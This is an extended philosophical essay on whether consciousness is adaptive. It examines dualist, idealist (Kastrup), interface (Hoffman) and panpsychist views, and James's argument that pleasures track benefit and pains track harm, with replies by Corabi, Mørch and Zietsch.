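David Hodgson, an Australian judge and philosopher, proposed an adaptive function for consciousness in reply to Flanagan and Polger's complaint that nobody had explained why we aren't zombies. He thought consciousness allows a kind of reasoning that no mechanism can carry out. Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near a sick parent, for example, may have good reasons on both sides, none of them decisive, and no common scale on which to weigh them. A mechanism can only follow laws, and Hodgson held that the laws of nature sometimes leave more than one option open. He thought a conscious person can grasp the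 competing reasons together and make a choice that no general law dictates, because each choice is a unique event. According to Hodgson, animals that could do this had an advantage, and he complained that no one had told him what was wrong with the idea.

Hodgson's claim about mechanisms is open to doubt, because computer programs now write arguments that weigh reasons of this sort, often well, although a defender of Hodgson could say that they learned how from text that conscious people wrote. Also, selection favours only abilities that tend to lead to better results. Suppose that the laws of physics give an animal an even chance of taking either of two paths, and one path is safer. If conscious animals take the safer path 60 per cent of the time, the laws give the wrong probability. If they take it half the time, they do no better than an animal that leaves it to chance, and selection has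 no reason to favour consciousness. Hodgson's argument therefore requires conscious choices to change the odds, and a gap in the laws is not enough.

### What it costs to deny causal closure

Interactionists must accept that some events in the brain don't have a sufficient physical cause. In Descartes's version, the mind slightly changed the shape of the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. If that happened, a complete account of the physical forces on the gland would wrongly predict that it kept its shape. In Robinson's chain, an ion gate would sometimes open when the physical conditions were not enough to open it.

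A more modern version relies on chance. According to quantum theory, physical conditions often fix only the probabilities of what happens next, so some events would lack a sufficient physical cause even if there were no minds. Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck later suggested that a mental intention could briefly raise the probability that a nerve ending releases its chemical signal. This would require no extra energy, but it would mean that quantum theory gives the wrong probabilities for brains.

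Robinson has another argument against such influence, which goes back to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. A person could describe two seconds of conscious experience in a few pages at most, whereas producing even a simple report of them takes millions of signals between nerve cells. Robinson thinks something with so little information couldn't determine something with so much. But the experience wouldn't need to specify every signal. One key press can start a program with millions of instructions, and Popper could say that the mind acts on a brain that is already prepared.

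Nobody has seen a feeling affect a nerve cell in this way, but a small influence would be hard to detect. Many nerve endings release their signal for only a fraction of the pulses that reach them. If conscious effort raised that fraction from 30 to 31 per cent, an experimenter would have to record more than 16,000 pulses with the effort and as many without it before the difference reached two standard errors. Even then, most neuroscientists would look for an ordinary physical cause, and reasonably so, because nobody can calculate from basic physics what the fraction should have been. Baysan points out that dualists, who already reject physicalism, need not accept closure.

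### A physics with room for consciousness

The physicist Adrian Kent has tried to describe what physics might look like if consciousness had effects. His *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) starts from the fact that we are conscious of very little of what happens in our brains. By his rough figures, the nerve cells of a brain send about 10 trillion signals a second, while people doing a simple word-recognition task process about 100 bits a second. So a theory of consciousness needs a rule for which physical facts show up in experience.

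He offers a deliberately crude one, which he calls a cartoon. Divide space into tiny cubes. Whenever the matter in a cube and its recent neighbours forms one of certain patterns, an elementary feeling occurs there, and an animal's consciousness is a cluster of these feelings. So far the feelings do nothing. Kent then changes the probabilities:

*true probability = C × quantum probability × A*

Here A is a weight that depends only on which feelings a possible history of the world contains, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose quantum theory gives two possible histories equal chances, and the one with more feelings has a weight of 1.02 while the other has a weight of 1. Their probabilities are then about 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. Over hundreds of millions of years, a bias like this could favour animals with more consciousness.

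In the cartoon, conscious animals do better because the laws of nature favour histories that contain feelings, not because feeling helps them find food, so the bias is not quite natural selection as Darwin understood it. Kent also has to make what he calls a very big assumption, that the patterns which produce feelings happen to be useful to brains for processing information. The weights apply to the whole history of the universe at once, which can produce effects that look like backward causation or signals faster than light. He also can't explain pleasure and pain, since the cartoon would work equally well if the two were swapped.

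The cartoon has an advantage over most of this debate because experiments could bear on ideas like it. Physicists can already show quantum interference with large molecules. Kent suggests trying viruses, then bacteria and larger creatures, to see whether quantum theory still predicts the results correctly, though he sees no clear reason to think viruses or bacteria are conscious. He would also like tests on animals and people if the technology ever allows them. He thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance that consciousness causes departures from quantum theory, and about a 3 per cent chance that anyone will detect them within fifty years. He expects many physicists would give much lower figures.

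### What evolution adds to the case for dualism

The main arguments for dualism don't depend on whether consciousness evolved. Chalmers argues that we can coherently conceive of zombies, exact physical copies of us that feel nothing, and concludes that the physical facts don't determine the facts about feeling. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. If she learns something when she first sees red, the physical facts were not all the facts.

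An evolutionary explanation wouldn't refute dualists either. The philosopher Steven Horst argues, much as Harnad does, that if we can't explain feelings in terms of the brain, an account of how they evolved won't supply the missing explanation.

Chalmers also uses zombies to argue that experience makes no difference to behaviour, since a zombie does everything we do. Braddock objects that this assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove, because removing consciousness would leave our behaviour unchanged only if consciousness did nothing to begin with. The objection is partly fair, but Chalmers's argument also relies on causal closure. An interactionist could accept that zombies are possible and say that in the zombies' world something else moves their bodies, or that some of their movements have no cause.

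Interactionist dualists might also use Kastrup's argument that consciousness would be useless if physicalism were true. Epiphenomenalists can't, because consciousness is useless on their view too. An identity theorist can reply to the interactionists that pain is a brain process and so has that process's effects. To answer this, they have to return to the zombie argument or the Mary argument and show that pain is not a brain process.

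Evolution does more to distinguish one kind of dualism from another. Kent asks us to imagine running from a tiger. If feelings have no effects, as epiphenomenalists hold, the laws might have made the runner aware of nothing, or only of the number of certain particles in the kneecaps, and the runner would have escaped just as well. Kent thinks that almost no simple law would make the runner aware of something as relevant as the tiger if feelings had no effects. An epiphenomenalist can answer that Chalmers's law is simple and ties experience to the brain's organisation, which in a fleeing animal is directed at responding to the tiger. Kent's argument therefore counts more against epiphenomenalism in general than against a version that includes Chalmers's law.

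Jackson also used evolution to defend epiphenomenalism, before he abandoned it. He argued that we shouldn't expect to understand how the brain produces feelings that have no effects, because understanding this never helped anyone survive. He imagined intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor who have a successful science of their surroundings but no idea what it leaves out. We may be in a similar position, but we have come to understand the insides of stars, though that understanding never helped our ancestors survive either. A physicalist who can't explain why activity in nerve cells should hurt could also use Jackson's argument to excuse the gap.

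## What idealists and panpsychists say about evolution

Many physicalists and dualists think that nothing on Earth felt anything for billions of years, until the right sort of nervous system evolved. Idealists and panpsychists deny that feeling ever began. If they are right, we don't have to explain how feeling arose from matter that felt nothing, only how evolution produced minds like ours.

### One mind seen from outside

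Kastrup thinks that consciousness was there from the beginning. On his view, set out in *The Universe in Consciousness* (2018), only a single mind exists, which he calls cosmic consciousness. Its experiences are something it does, as a dance is something a dancer does. Rocks, oceans and stars are what its thoughts look like to us. Living things are what separate minds look like, each a part of the one mind that has become cut off from the rest. A brain scan therefore shows a person's inner life from outside, a little as tears show grief.

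Kastrup thinks that before life began there were thoughts but no perceptions, because perceiving requires a boundary with something beyond it. The first such boundary formed with the origin of life. He accepts the usual account of natural selection after that, and says in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Bernardo Kastrup, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin* that the separate minds still around are those that were better at surviving and reproducing. In his view, planning and self-reflection evolved because they were useful, or as side effects of something useful. He thinks an amoeba has feelings but doesn't reflect on its existence.

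Watson, a computer scientist who studies evolution, raised the usual puzzle with Kastrup, that we can describe how these abilities evolved without mentioning experience. Kastrup answered that the abilities are made of experience, because there was nothing else to make them from. This also deals with the exclusion argument. If the brain process that makes a burned person swear is the pain as it looks from outside, the process and the pain aren't rival causes.

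### Probes, pills and comas

Coyne argued that consciousness depends on the brain because we can change or remove it by interfering with the brain. Kastrup replies that the surgeon's probe and the swallowed pill are, like the brain, appearances of mental processes. In his view, when a pill changes someone's mood, one mental process acts on another, which is familiar, since a sad thought can also change a mood.

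He also points to a 2014 study that compared brain scans of patients with dissociative identity disorder, who seem to have several personalities, with scans of actors imitating them. The scans differed, so a divided mind looks different from outside. But physicalists would predict this too, because they hold that people in different mental states must be in different brain states. The brain evidence is therefore compatible with idealism but gives no reason to adopt it.

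Coma and anaesthesia are harder for an idealist, because experience seems to stop. The NESS (2012), a sceptics' website, argues against Kastrup that a deeply comatose brain has no mind. But Kastrup holds that a living body is the appearance of experiences, so he has to say that a comatose patient, whose body is still alive, is still having some. He points out that people have experiences they can't report, even to themselves, and he is willing to say that the workings of the liver correspond to experiences of this kind. However, he could say the same of any patient who seemed to feel nothing, so no such patient could count against his view.

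### From "physicalism fails" to "idealism is true"

Even if Kastrup's argument against physicalism succeeds, it doesn't follow that consciousness was there from the beginning. A dualist can also reject physicalism but say that feelings first appeared when brains did. Panpsychists agree with Kastrup that consciousness was there from the beginning, but don't think that everything is one mind.

Kastrup therefore needs other arguments for idealism. He rejects interactionism because physics seems to be causally closed, and he rejects panpsychism because he thinks tiny minds can't add up to a large one. He also says idealism is simpler than its rivals because it assumes only one kind of thing. But physicalism does too, and an idealist must add that the thoughts of the cosmic mind behave exactly as physicists' equations describe. Kastrup says physicists' mathematics would carry over to the cosmic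 mind without loss of predictive power. If so, no experiment in physics could distinguish idealism from physicalism.

Identity theorists can also use his defence of the usefulness of feeling, because they agree that the pain and the brain process are one thing, though they take that thing to be physical. The idealist's real advantage is not having to explain how something physical could be an experience.

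### Separate minds

In return, idealists have to explain why there are many minds. Kastrup and his co-authors admit this in Scientific American's *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?* and propose dissociation as the answer. In dissociative identity disorder, some of a person's thoughts and feelings lose their normal connections with the others. Kastrup cites a German woman who had several personalities, some of which said they were blind. When one of these was in control, her eyes were open but the usual brain activity for sight was missing. He thinks something similar happened to the cosmic mind, and that this is why we can't read each other's thoughts.

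The case shows at most that one person's mind can divide, and everything we know about the disorder comes from people with brains. In Conscious Entities' *Alters of the Cosmos* (2018), Peter Hankins asked why the parts of a divided cosmic mind should look like evolved animals, and how sex between two of them makes a third. In *Looking back, looking forward, and the "tyrant in me"* (2018), Kastrup quotes another of Hankins's questions: if a divided mind produces bodies, why doesn't a patient with several personalities grow several bodies? Kastrup has a reasonable answer to this within his theory. A division of the cosmic mind looks like a body, while a division within one person's mind looks like a pattern in that person's brain.

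The question about sex is more serious, because in evolution living things merge as well as divide. Certain amoebae live alone in the soil until food runs out. Thousands of them then crawl together and form a slug, which travels toward light as a single body. Kastrup thinks each amoeba has its own mind. If the slug has one mind, then thousands of minds have merged, and Kastrup's objection to panpsychists is much weaker. Otherwise, the slug is a crowd of minds that looks and behaves like a single animal. In that case, looking and behaving like one organism isn't a reliable sign of having one mind, and Kastrup uses that sign to decide where one mind ends and another begins.

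### What selection can do for an idealist

Selection can explain some of the structure of experience if experiences have effects. An animal to which ripe fruit looks different from leaves will find more fruit. This advantage doesn't require the fruit to look red, since any colour that stood out would work as well.

The same goes for valence. Suppose hunger is unpleasant for one animal, which eats, and pleasant for another, which starves. Selection will favour the first, but only because creatures try to end unpleasant feelings. If creatures sought pain and avoided pleasure, selection would have made hunger pleasant. Selection depends on the effects feelings already have, so the idealist must find another explanation for why creatures avoid unpleasant ones.

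In his Mind Matters News interview, Kastrup went further and suggested that feeling may also guide evolution at a deeper level. The universe may sense, instinctively and without a plan, whether things are getting "warmer" or "colder", and this may influence which mutations occur. He says that nobody has enough data to show that mutations are random. But by "random" biologists mean only that mutations don't occur *because* they would be useful, and they have tested this. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed them to a virus. If the virus had prompted the bacteria to become resistant, each culture should have ended up with about the same number of resistant cells. Instead, most had few or none and a few had a great many, as expected if the mutations had occurred by chance before the virus arrived, in some cultures early enough to leave many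 descendants. A subtler bias could still exist, though Kastrup says that his idealism doesn't need one.

### Hoffman's argument from fitness

Kastrup also has to explain why the cosmic mind's thoughts look like tables and trees to us, and he draws on the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman. Hoffman argues in *Consciousness and the Interface Theory of Perception* that evolution has given us perceptions that are useful rather than true. He compares them to icons on a computer screen. A file's icon may be round and blue though nothing in the computer is, and it is useful because it hides the circuits. Space, time and physical objects may be icons of this kind.

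His main example involves animals that look for water. Too little water is bad for them because they die of thirst, and too much is bad because they drown. Suppose that a pool holds between 1 and 100 units of water, that each of the four ranges below is equally likely, and that an animal can see only two colours:

| Water in the pool | Payoff | What the truthful animal sees | What the tuned animal sees |
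|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1 | red | red |
| 26–50 | 9 | red | green |
| 51–75 | 9 | green | green |
| 76–100 | 1 | green | red |

For the truthful animal, green always means more water than red. But its red and green pools are both worth 5 on average, so its eyesight doesn't help it choose. If it comes across two pools and drinks from one, it gets 5 on average. The tuned animal can't tell a puddle from a flood, but its green pools are always worth 9. It finds at least one green pool three times out of four and otherwise gets 1, so it averages (¾ × 9) + (¼ × 1) = 7. Because it gets more than the truthful animal, its descendants will take over. Hoffman reports that strategies like the tuned animal's drove truthful ones to extinction in most of a large series of simulated contests.

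The result depends on how few colours the animals can see and on what the water is worth. If they had four colours, one for each range, the truthful animal could learn which colours were good and would also get 7. In a drought, the four payoffs might be 1, 4, 6 and 9. The truthful animal's green pools would then be worth 7.5 and its red ones 2.5, so it would get 6.25 on average, while both of the tuned animal's colours would be worth 5. Angelucci and co-authors defend the general point in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, arguing that an animal whose perceptions are at least partly accurate should do better in a changing environment.

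Hoffman and his colleagues have a theorem that is meant to hold much more widely. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) compare two ways of using the same senses. The "Truth" strategy works out the most likely state of the world and acts as if it were the actual one. The "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff over all the possible states. They show that if payoffs and probabilities are chosen at random and an animal has *n* possible perceptions, Fitness-only strictly beats Truth with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This minimum is a third for four perceptions and about 98 per cent for a hundred.

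In their worked example, an animal chooses between two smells, each of which could come from any of three foods worth 20, 4 and 3. The likeliest source of the first smell is the food worth 4, and the likeliest source of the second is the food worth 3. An animal using the Truth strategy goes by the likeliest source, so it chooses the first smell, which is worth 5 on average. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy chooses the second smell, which is worth 6.6 on average because it comes from the food worth 20 one time in five.

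This shows that acting on one's single best guess can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that accurate information is useless. Fitness-only needs the correct probabilities of the three foods to work out its averages, so in a sense it acts on more information about the world than Truth does. The theorem also covers payoffs that differ greatly between nearly identical situations. In nature, 50 units of water are usually worth about as much as 51, so the payoff in the most likely state tends to be a fair guide to the payoffs in the others, and the two strategies will agree more often than the formula suggests.

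### Whether the argument defeats itself

Hoffman starts from animals that compete for resources and pass on genes, and concludes that animals, resources and genes are icons. In *Debunking interface theory*, Bagwell (2023) argues that this is self-defeating because the conclusion takes away the facts the argument started from.

Hoffman himself raises the related worry that if selection favours untrue perceptions, it may also favour unreliable logic and mathematics, in which case nobody should trust his theorems. He thinks selection does favour reliable reasoning, because an animal that reasons badly about its payoffs loses out, but he calls the question open. The theorem doesn't mention genes or animals. It needs only variants of some kind that get payoffs and multiply accordingly, and the idea that natural selection applies to anything of this sort is known as Universal Darwinism. Bagwell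 thinks that appealing to Universal Darwinism leads to a dilemma. Hoffman needs the world behind the icons to contain variants that compete and multiply. If he knows that it does, we can know something important about that world after all. If he doesn't know, he can't say that our senses evolved as his theorem describes.

A more modest version of the argument avoids this. The abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) makes the result conditional on the standard assumption that perception involves working out the state of the objective world. The theorem would then count against scientists who believe both that we perceive the world as it is and that natural selection is the reason. They could give up either belief, so this version doesn't show that the physical world is an illusion. *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories*, a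 reply to Bagwell, makes the much stronger claim that there is zero probability that selection has shaped any perceptual system to represent the world's true structure.

Even if our perceptions are only icons, what lies behind them needn't be conscious. To argue that it is, Hoffman relies partly on a separate theorem meant to show that experiences can't be functional properties of the brain. The animals in his contests don't need to feel anything either, since the tuned animal would win by just as much if "red" and "green" were unfelt signals.

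### Why feeling might go all the way down

Panpsychists have an older evolutionary argument. In *Body and Mind with Other Essays*, the Victorian mathematician William Clifford reasoned that we descend from very simple organisms by tiny steps, and that feeling could not have appeared suddenly at any step. Even the simplest organisms must therefore have something of the same kind as our feelings, only far simpler. Living things came from lifeless matter and consist of the same stuff, so all matter must also contain something of this kind, which he called mind-stuff.

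Clifford used the word "consciousness" only for large, organised collections of these elementary feelings, and thought that a feeling by itself belonged to nobody. In January 1878 The Spectator found this "very amusing", because it meant there could be feeling "without a 'who' at all".

In his discussion of mind-stuff in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James agreed that a theory of continuous evolution has trouble explaining how consciousness could arrive late. He saw that making the first feelings very faint doesn't help, and compared this to a character in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying it is very small. Going from no feeling to a faint one would still break the continuity.

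But evolution requires only that inherited changes be small, and a small change can have a sudden effect. Cooling water by one more degree can turn it to ice, and adding a little uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. Physicists can explain these thresholds, but nobody can explain why there would be one for feeling. So the argument persuades only people who already think that no arrangement of unfeeling parts could feel, and they don't need evolution to reach its conclusion.

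### Experience as the inside of matter

Modern panpsychists more often rely on an idea of Bertrand Russell's. He argued that physics describes what matter does but leaves open what it is like in itself. An electron's charge, for example, is defined by how the electron attracts and repels other things. The astronomer Arthur Eddington added that we know one piece of matter from within, our own brain, and that what we find there is experience. Russellian panpsychists think the simplest guess is that the rest of matter is similar inside. Kastrup finds this guess reasonable up to a point, but he denies that the inner side of matter must be divided into tiny pieces just because matter is made of particles.

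On this view, experience is what has charge and mass, so it doesn't compete with them as an extra cause. Pain can therefore make someone guard a burned hand even if physics is causally closed. Evolution has to rearrange experience rather than create it, much as it made elephants heavy without creating mass. Kastrup quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson, who writes that evolution brought about a "spectacular enlargement and fine-tuning" of experience, as it did of bodies.

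Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry* supports such views with the replacement argument, that something unfelt could do the same job as consciousness. But panpsychism doesn't escape the puzzle that easily. If we swapped the inner natures of two kinds of matter and left everything they do unchanged, animals would behave as before. What their experiences were like would still make no difference to selection, unless, as the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch holds, pain by its nature makes a creature try to avoid it.

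### How small minds could make a large one

James also raised the objection that panpsychists still find hardest to answer, known as the combination problem. If twelve men stand close together and each thinks of one word of a sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. In the same way, each of the trillions of particles in a brain might feel something without there being a person who has a headache.

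Kastrup thinks that the philosopher Sam Coleman has the best version of the combination problem for panpsychism. In Coleman's example, a tiny subject that sees only blue and another that sees only red combine into a larger subject that sees purple. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms still exist after they combine into water, but neither of the original points of view survives, because the larger subject doesn't see only blue or only red. The philosopher William Seager suggests that the larger subject absorbs the smaller ones, which stop existing. Coleman replies that a point of view is by nature closed off from others, so it has nothing to contribute *as* a point of view to the one that replaces it. The larger subject would then appear as inexplicably as feeling appears from unfeeling matter, which is the problem panpsychists adopted their view to avoid.

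A panpsychist could suggest that tiny subjects combine into one wherever matter is organised in certain ways, such as in brains that integrate a lot of information. Selection might have favoured such brains because they guide behaviour well. But a brain would guide behaviour just as well if its particles had their separate feelings and the animal as a whole felt nothing. Panpsychism explains why there is feeling in an animal, but the panpsychist must still explain why the animal itself feels anything. Clifford's argument makes this harder, because if our ancestors were once mere collections of tiny subjects and we are not, then some generation contained the first animal that was a subject in its own right, which is the sort of sudden beginning he thought impossible.

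## Why pleasures go with what helps us and pains with what harms us

Eating is pleasant when we are hungry, and so is resting when we are tired. Burns, thirst and suffocation are unpleasant. With some exceptions, pleasures go with what helps an animal survive and reproduce, and pains with what harms it. William James thought this match shows that feelings affect what animals do. If he was right, the match counts against epiphenomenalism, and perhaps against anyone who thinks consciousness is a useless byproduct or an accident.

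### James's argument

In *The Principles of Psychology*, James imagined an animal that enjoyed suffocating. If the pleasure was strong enough to make it put its head under water, it would live only four or five minutes. Animals that hated suffocating would leave more young, so natural selection can explain why suffocation is unpleasant, but only if feelings affect behaviour. If they don't, James saw no reason why burning couldn't feel delightful and breathing agonizing.

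The epiphenomenalist William Robinson sets the argument out in steps:

1. Pleasant feelings mostly go with beneficial things, and unpleasant feelings with harmful ones.
2. If the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain this.
3. If it does have an effect, natural selection can explain it.
4. So the hypothesis that pleasure and pain have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

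Physicalists and interactionists both accept that feelings have effects, so both seem to have an advantage over epiphenomenalists.

James knew that people enjoy some things that are bad for them, such as getting drunk, but he thought these exceptions involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal. Gaudry (2018), in *Liking What's Good for You*, adds that some pleasures that harm us now used to help us. A taste for sugar and salt helped people who could rarely get either, and it does harm now only because both are plentiful.

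The sugar example also shows that the match has two parts. Pleasure goes with what we pursue, and what we pursue usually helps us. Only the first part holds for someone who eats too much sugar, since they like it and keep eating it even though it harms them. Selection would make animals avoid most harmful things even if they felt nothing, so James has to explain why the things we avoid feel bad.

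The usual reply to James is that the match between our feelings and what helps or harms us could be a byproduct. Klein argues that James had already allowed for this, because he explained other mental traits as byproducts. One was the paralysing fear of heights, which varies widely from person to person and does more obvious harm than good. But everybody has the pleasures and pains of survival, and they form a complex and precise pattern. Klein illustrates this with a catalogue of pains by James's contemporary Grant Allen, which runs from chapped lips to gallstones and amputations. Almost everyone finds breaking a limb worse than losing a hair, and breaking a limb is also more dangerous. The feelings also match specific needs, since a dehydrated person wants water and someone short of sodium craves salt.

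Like Nichols and Grantham, Klein treats complexity as a sign of selection, but he counts precision as a sign too. His example is an Australian triggerplant, whose flower swings a pollen-bearing column onto any insect that lands on it. This works only if the column and petals have the right sizes and shapes. He grants that one feeling might accompany a brain state by accident, but denies that so many would fit so well by accident.

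An epiphenomenalist can answer that a by-product of a complex trait can itself be complex. Selection shaped a hawk's wing, and the wing's shadow has a precise outline although selection never favoured the shadow. Selection could likewise have made the brain respond more strongly to more serious injuries, and if stronger responses always felt worse, more serious injuries would feel worse too. But explaining why pain feels bad apparently requires a special law, unlike explaining a shadow or the weight of the polar bear's coat.

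According to Gaudry, Robinson replies to James that epiphenomenalism's rivals have gaps that are just as bad, because they can't explain how a nonphysical sensation moves a body or why a certain brain process is a sensation at all.

### Why having effects is not enough

The philosopher Joseph Corabi defended James against Robinson in 2008 and later changed his mind. Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, concludes that no argument of this kind works. As with the idealist's account of hunger, the problem is that James took it for granted that animals seek what they enjoy. Suppose that the laws connecting feelings with behaviour were the other way round:

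| | Suffocating is unpleasant | Suffocating is pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Animals flee what is unpleasant and seek what is pleasant | The animal comes up for air | The animal drowns |
| Animals flee what is pleasant and seek what is unpleasant | The animal drowns | The animal comes up for air |

In the second row, selection favours animals that enjoy suffocating and that eat even though they find it unpleasant. They would be as healthy as we are, but their lives would be miserable. Selection can determine the right column in either row but not the row itself, because it doesn't act on the laws that connect feelings with behaviour.

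Robinson accepts this point, though he disagrees with Corabi about what needs explaining. Corabi wants to start from specific facts, such as that a certain kind of cut produces a certain quality of pain. Robinson thinks this detail is a distraction. Once a harmful thing is unpleasant enough for animals to avoid it, selection has little effect on exactly how unpleasant it is, so the general match is all James could hope to explain.

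Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, and the psychologist Brendan Zietsch agree with Corabi that James's explanation is incomplete. To predict the match, a theory has to imply that pain makes creatures avoid things, not just that pain has some effect.

### What each view predicts

Identity theory doesn't by itself imply that pleasures go with what helps us and pains with what harms us. If pain is a brain process, it has effects, but the theory leaves open which process it is. As far as we can tell from how pain feels, it might have turned out to be the process that makes us seek more of something, in which case we would pursue painful things and thrive on them.

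An identity theorist may reply that if pain is the process that drives avoidance, it could not have been anything else, just as water could not have been anything but H2O. Corabi answers that a theory can make a fact necessary without giving us any reason to expect it. Mørch supports him with an extreme case. The claim that everything that happens is necessary implies that a certain oak could not have had a different number of leaves, but it doesn't help anyone predict the number, and counting the leaves doesn't confirm the claim. Identity theorists can also say that identities need no explanation, since nobody asks why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Mørch replies that the identity of pain with a brain process seems arbitrary in a way that other identities don't. Many physicalists accept that they have to explain why it seems arbitrary, and some look for the answer in the peculiar way we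 think about our own experiences.

Functionalists who *define* pain as the state that makes a creature protect itself do predict the match. The animals in the second row are impossible on their definition, because whatever made them flee would count as pain. Mørch objects that if this were all we meant by "pain", the match would not puzzle anyone. We also think of pain as something that feels like *this*, and we can still ask why the state that makes us flee feels like this. Functionalists who present their theory as a discovery about pain rather than a definition are in the same position as identity theorists. Illusionists have an easier task. They deny that there is an inner feel that might have been different, so they have to explain only why we judge our pains to be bad. A brain that keeps track of what it is trying to escape would probably make that judgment.

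Interactionists need two sets of laws, one for how the brain produces feelings and one for how feelings affect the brain. Natural selection can change which situations cause pain, but not what pain does to the brain. Interactionists can explain why pain goes with harm by adding a law that pain drives creatures away from its cause. But epiphenomenalists can explain it with an equally specific law, that whichever brain process drives creatures away from something also produces an unpleasant feeling, so both sides assume roughly as much as they explain.

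Zietsch reports another suggestion by Robinson, that "pleasure" may refer to whatever feeling the brain's reward system happens to produce. The match between pleasure and what helps us would then need no explanation. But if the reward system had produced a feeling like toothache, "pleasure" would have referred to that, and we still want to know why the reward system doesn't feel that way.

Panpsychists who take experience to be the inner side of matter have the same difficulty. If they think our experiences are made up of tiny ones, they have to explain why the tiny experiences in a fleeing animal's brain add up to something unpleasant. If they think extra laws produce our experiences from tiny ones, those laws could have been different, just as the dualist's could.

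### How surprising the match is

If no view explains the match without building it in, the match might be luck, but Zietsch thinks this is extremely unlikely. His rough calculation uses thirteen situations that would have mattered to our ancestors, such as going hungry, touching something hot, facing rejection, having sex and receiving a kindness. If each had been equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all thirteen would feel as they do would be (1/3)¹³, or 1 in 1,594,323.

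This treats the thirteen feelings as separate draws, but they may not be. Suppose the brain has one system that responds to rewards and one that responds to threats, and all our pleasant and unpleasant feelings come from these two. Selection would connect hunger, burns and rejection to the threat system whether or not its activity felt like anything. Chance would then determine only how each system's activity feels. With three possibilities for each system, there are nine combinations, so the chance of getting ours is 1 in 9.

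Real brains are probably somewhere in between, since fear, thirst and disgust use partly different circuits. Worse injuries also mostly hurt more. If a feeling could have become stronger, become weaker or stayed the same as the brain's response grew, the chance that both systems would come out right on this too is 1 in 81. The probability therefore depends on how many independent links there are between brain processes and feelings, and we can't find that out by listing more situations. Mørch considers the pattern as a whole and says only that the chance of a different pattern is more than half, perhaps far more.

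The less likely the match is to arise by chance, the more it supports a theory that explains it. Suppose a theory predicts the match with certainty, and someone at first considers the theory 100 times less likely than a rival that leaves the match to chance. If the chance of a match were 1 in 1,594,323, that person should come to think the theory almost 16,000 times more likely than the rival. If it were 1 in 9, they should still think the theory about 11 times less likely.

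### Pain that repels because of how it feels

Mørch thinks there is such a theory. On her "phenomenal powers view", pain makes creatures try to avoid it *because* of how it feels, and pleasure makes them try to prolong it for the same sort of reason. According to most accounts of causation, what pain does depends on something other than how it feels, such as a law of nature. If Mørch is right, the second row of the table is impossible, and selection explains the rest in the way James said. Her view also needs just one principle, whereas interactionists and epiphenomenalists need a separate law for each kind of feeling.

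To support this view, Mørch imagines a woman called Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and has lived in such isolation that she doesn't know how people react to it. One day her condition disappears, and she steps on a nail and feels pain for the first time. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once, without having to see it happen several times, that she and anyone else who felt this would try to get away from it unless they had some reason not to. By contrast, nobody could tell just from looking at a stone that it would fall when dropped.

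In a later paper, *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch changes the story so that Maya can't observe avoidance even in herself. Curious about pain, Maya touches a live wire and holds on until the current stops. Mørch thinks Maya would still know what the pain was pushing her to do. Mørch grants that we seem able to imagine pain having no effects, or having strange effects because some outside law links it to them. But she can't imagine that the way pain feels could *itself* make someone want more of it.

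Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, says he can imagine a creature drawn to pain by its painfulness. He agrees it would be very weird, but he thinks it seems absurd to us because it would be so irrational. He argues that pain gives us a reason to avoid it, which is not the same as making us avoid it. As evidence, he says that a person whose experiences of red and green are swapped doesn't seem absurd, although experiences of colour presumably influence us as much as pains do. Mørch replies that imagining that nothing is really good or bad doesn't make it any easier to imagine pain attracting someone by its feel. She also suggests that experiences of colour may have very weak powers that stronger feelings drown out. Both arguments depend on what a philosopher can imagine, so it is hard to give either much weight.

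Zietsch doubts that any of us can judge Maya's case. We have associated pain with injury since before we can remember, and we keep that association even when told that Maya lacks it. Mørch answers that strong associations don't usually stop us from imagining the alternative. Even small children expect, perhaps innately, that a moving object will push another when they collide, yet we can easily picture one billiard ball hitting another and stopping while the second stays where it was.

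Some people seek pain, which seems to be a direct counterexample to the phenomenal powers view. Mørch says that masochists are after something that comes with the pain, such as sexual pleasure or the release of the body's own opioids. They like particular pains in particular settings, and dislike a toothache as much as anyone. Zietsch offers himself as a harder case. He often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, and says he notices no other pleasure that he gets from it. When he bites almost hard enough to cause damage, he stops liking it. A defender of Mørch could say that the gentle bite hurts without being unpleasant, and that only unpleasantness repels. This is reasonable if "unpleasant" describes how the bite feels. If it means only that he avoids the bite, the view is true by definition and explains nothing.

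The same distinction matters for pain asymbolia, in which people recognise pain but don't mind it. Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who concluded that ordinary pain combines a sensation with an unpleasantness, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. Some patients have reportedly had the reverse, feeling something unpleasant that they couldn't describe any further. Mørch compares pain to flavour, which seems to be a single thing until a cold removes the smell and leaves the taste. If she and Grahek are right, asymbolia doesn't count against her view, because people with the condition have lost the part of pain that repels. The evidence fits her view but doesn't confirm it, since the brain damage may have removed more than the unpleasantness.

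If burns, hunger and fear all feel bad because of a single, separate component of unpleasantness, the match between bad feelings and harm involves fewer coincidences, and there is less for phenomenal powers to explain.

Zietsch's best objection is that pain and the effort to avoid it depend on different parts of the brain, so a skilled enough surgeon could in principle reconnect them and make the same pain lead to a different effort. Mørch has to deny that this is possible. A panpsychist could defend her by saying that the activity in those parts is what experience looks like from outside, so the operation would change the feeling too. Dualists and physicalists have no similar answer readily available.

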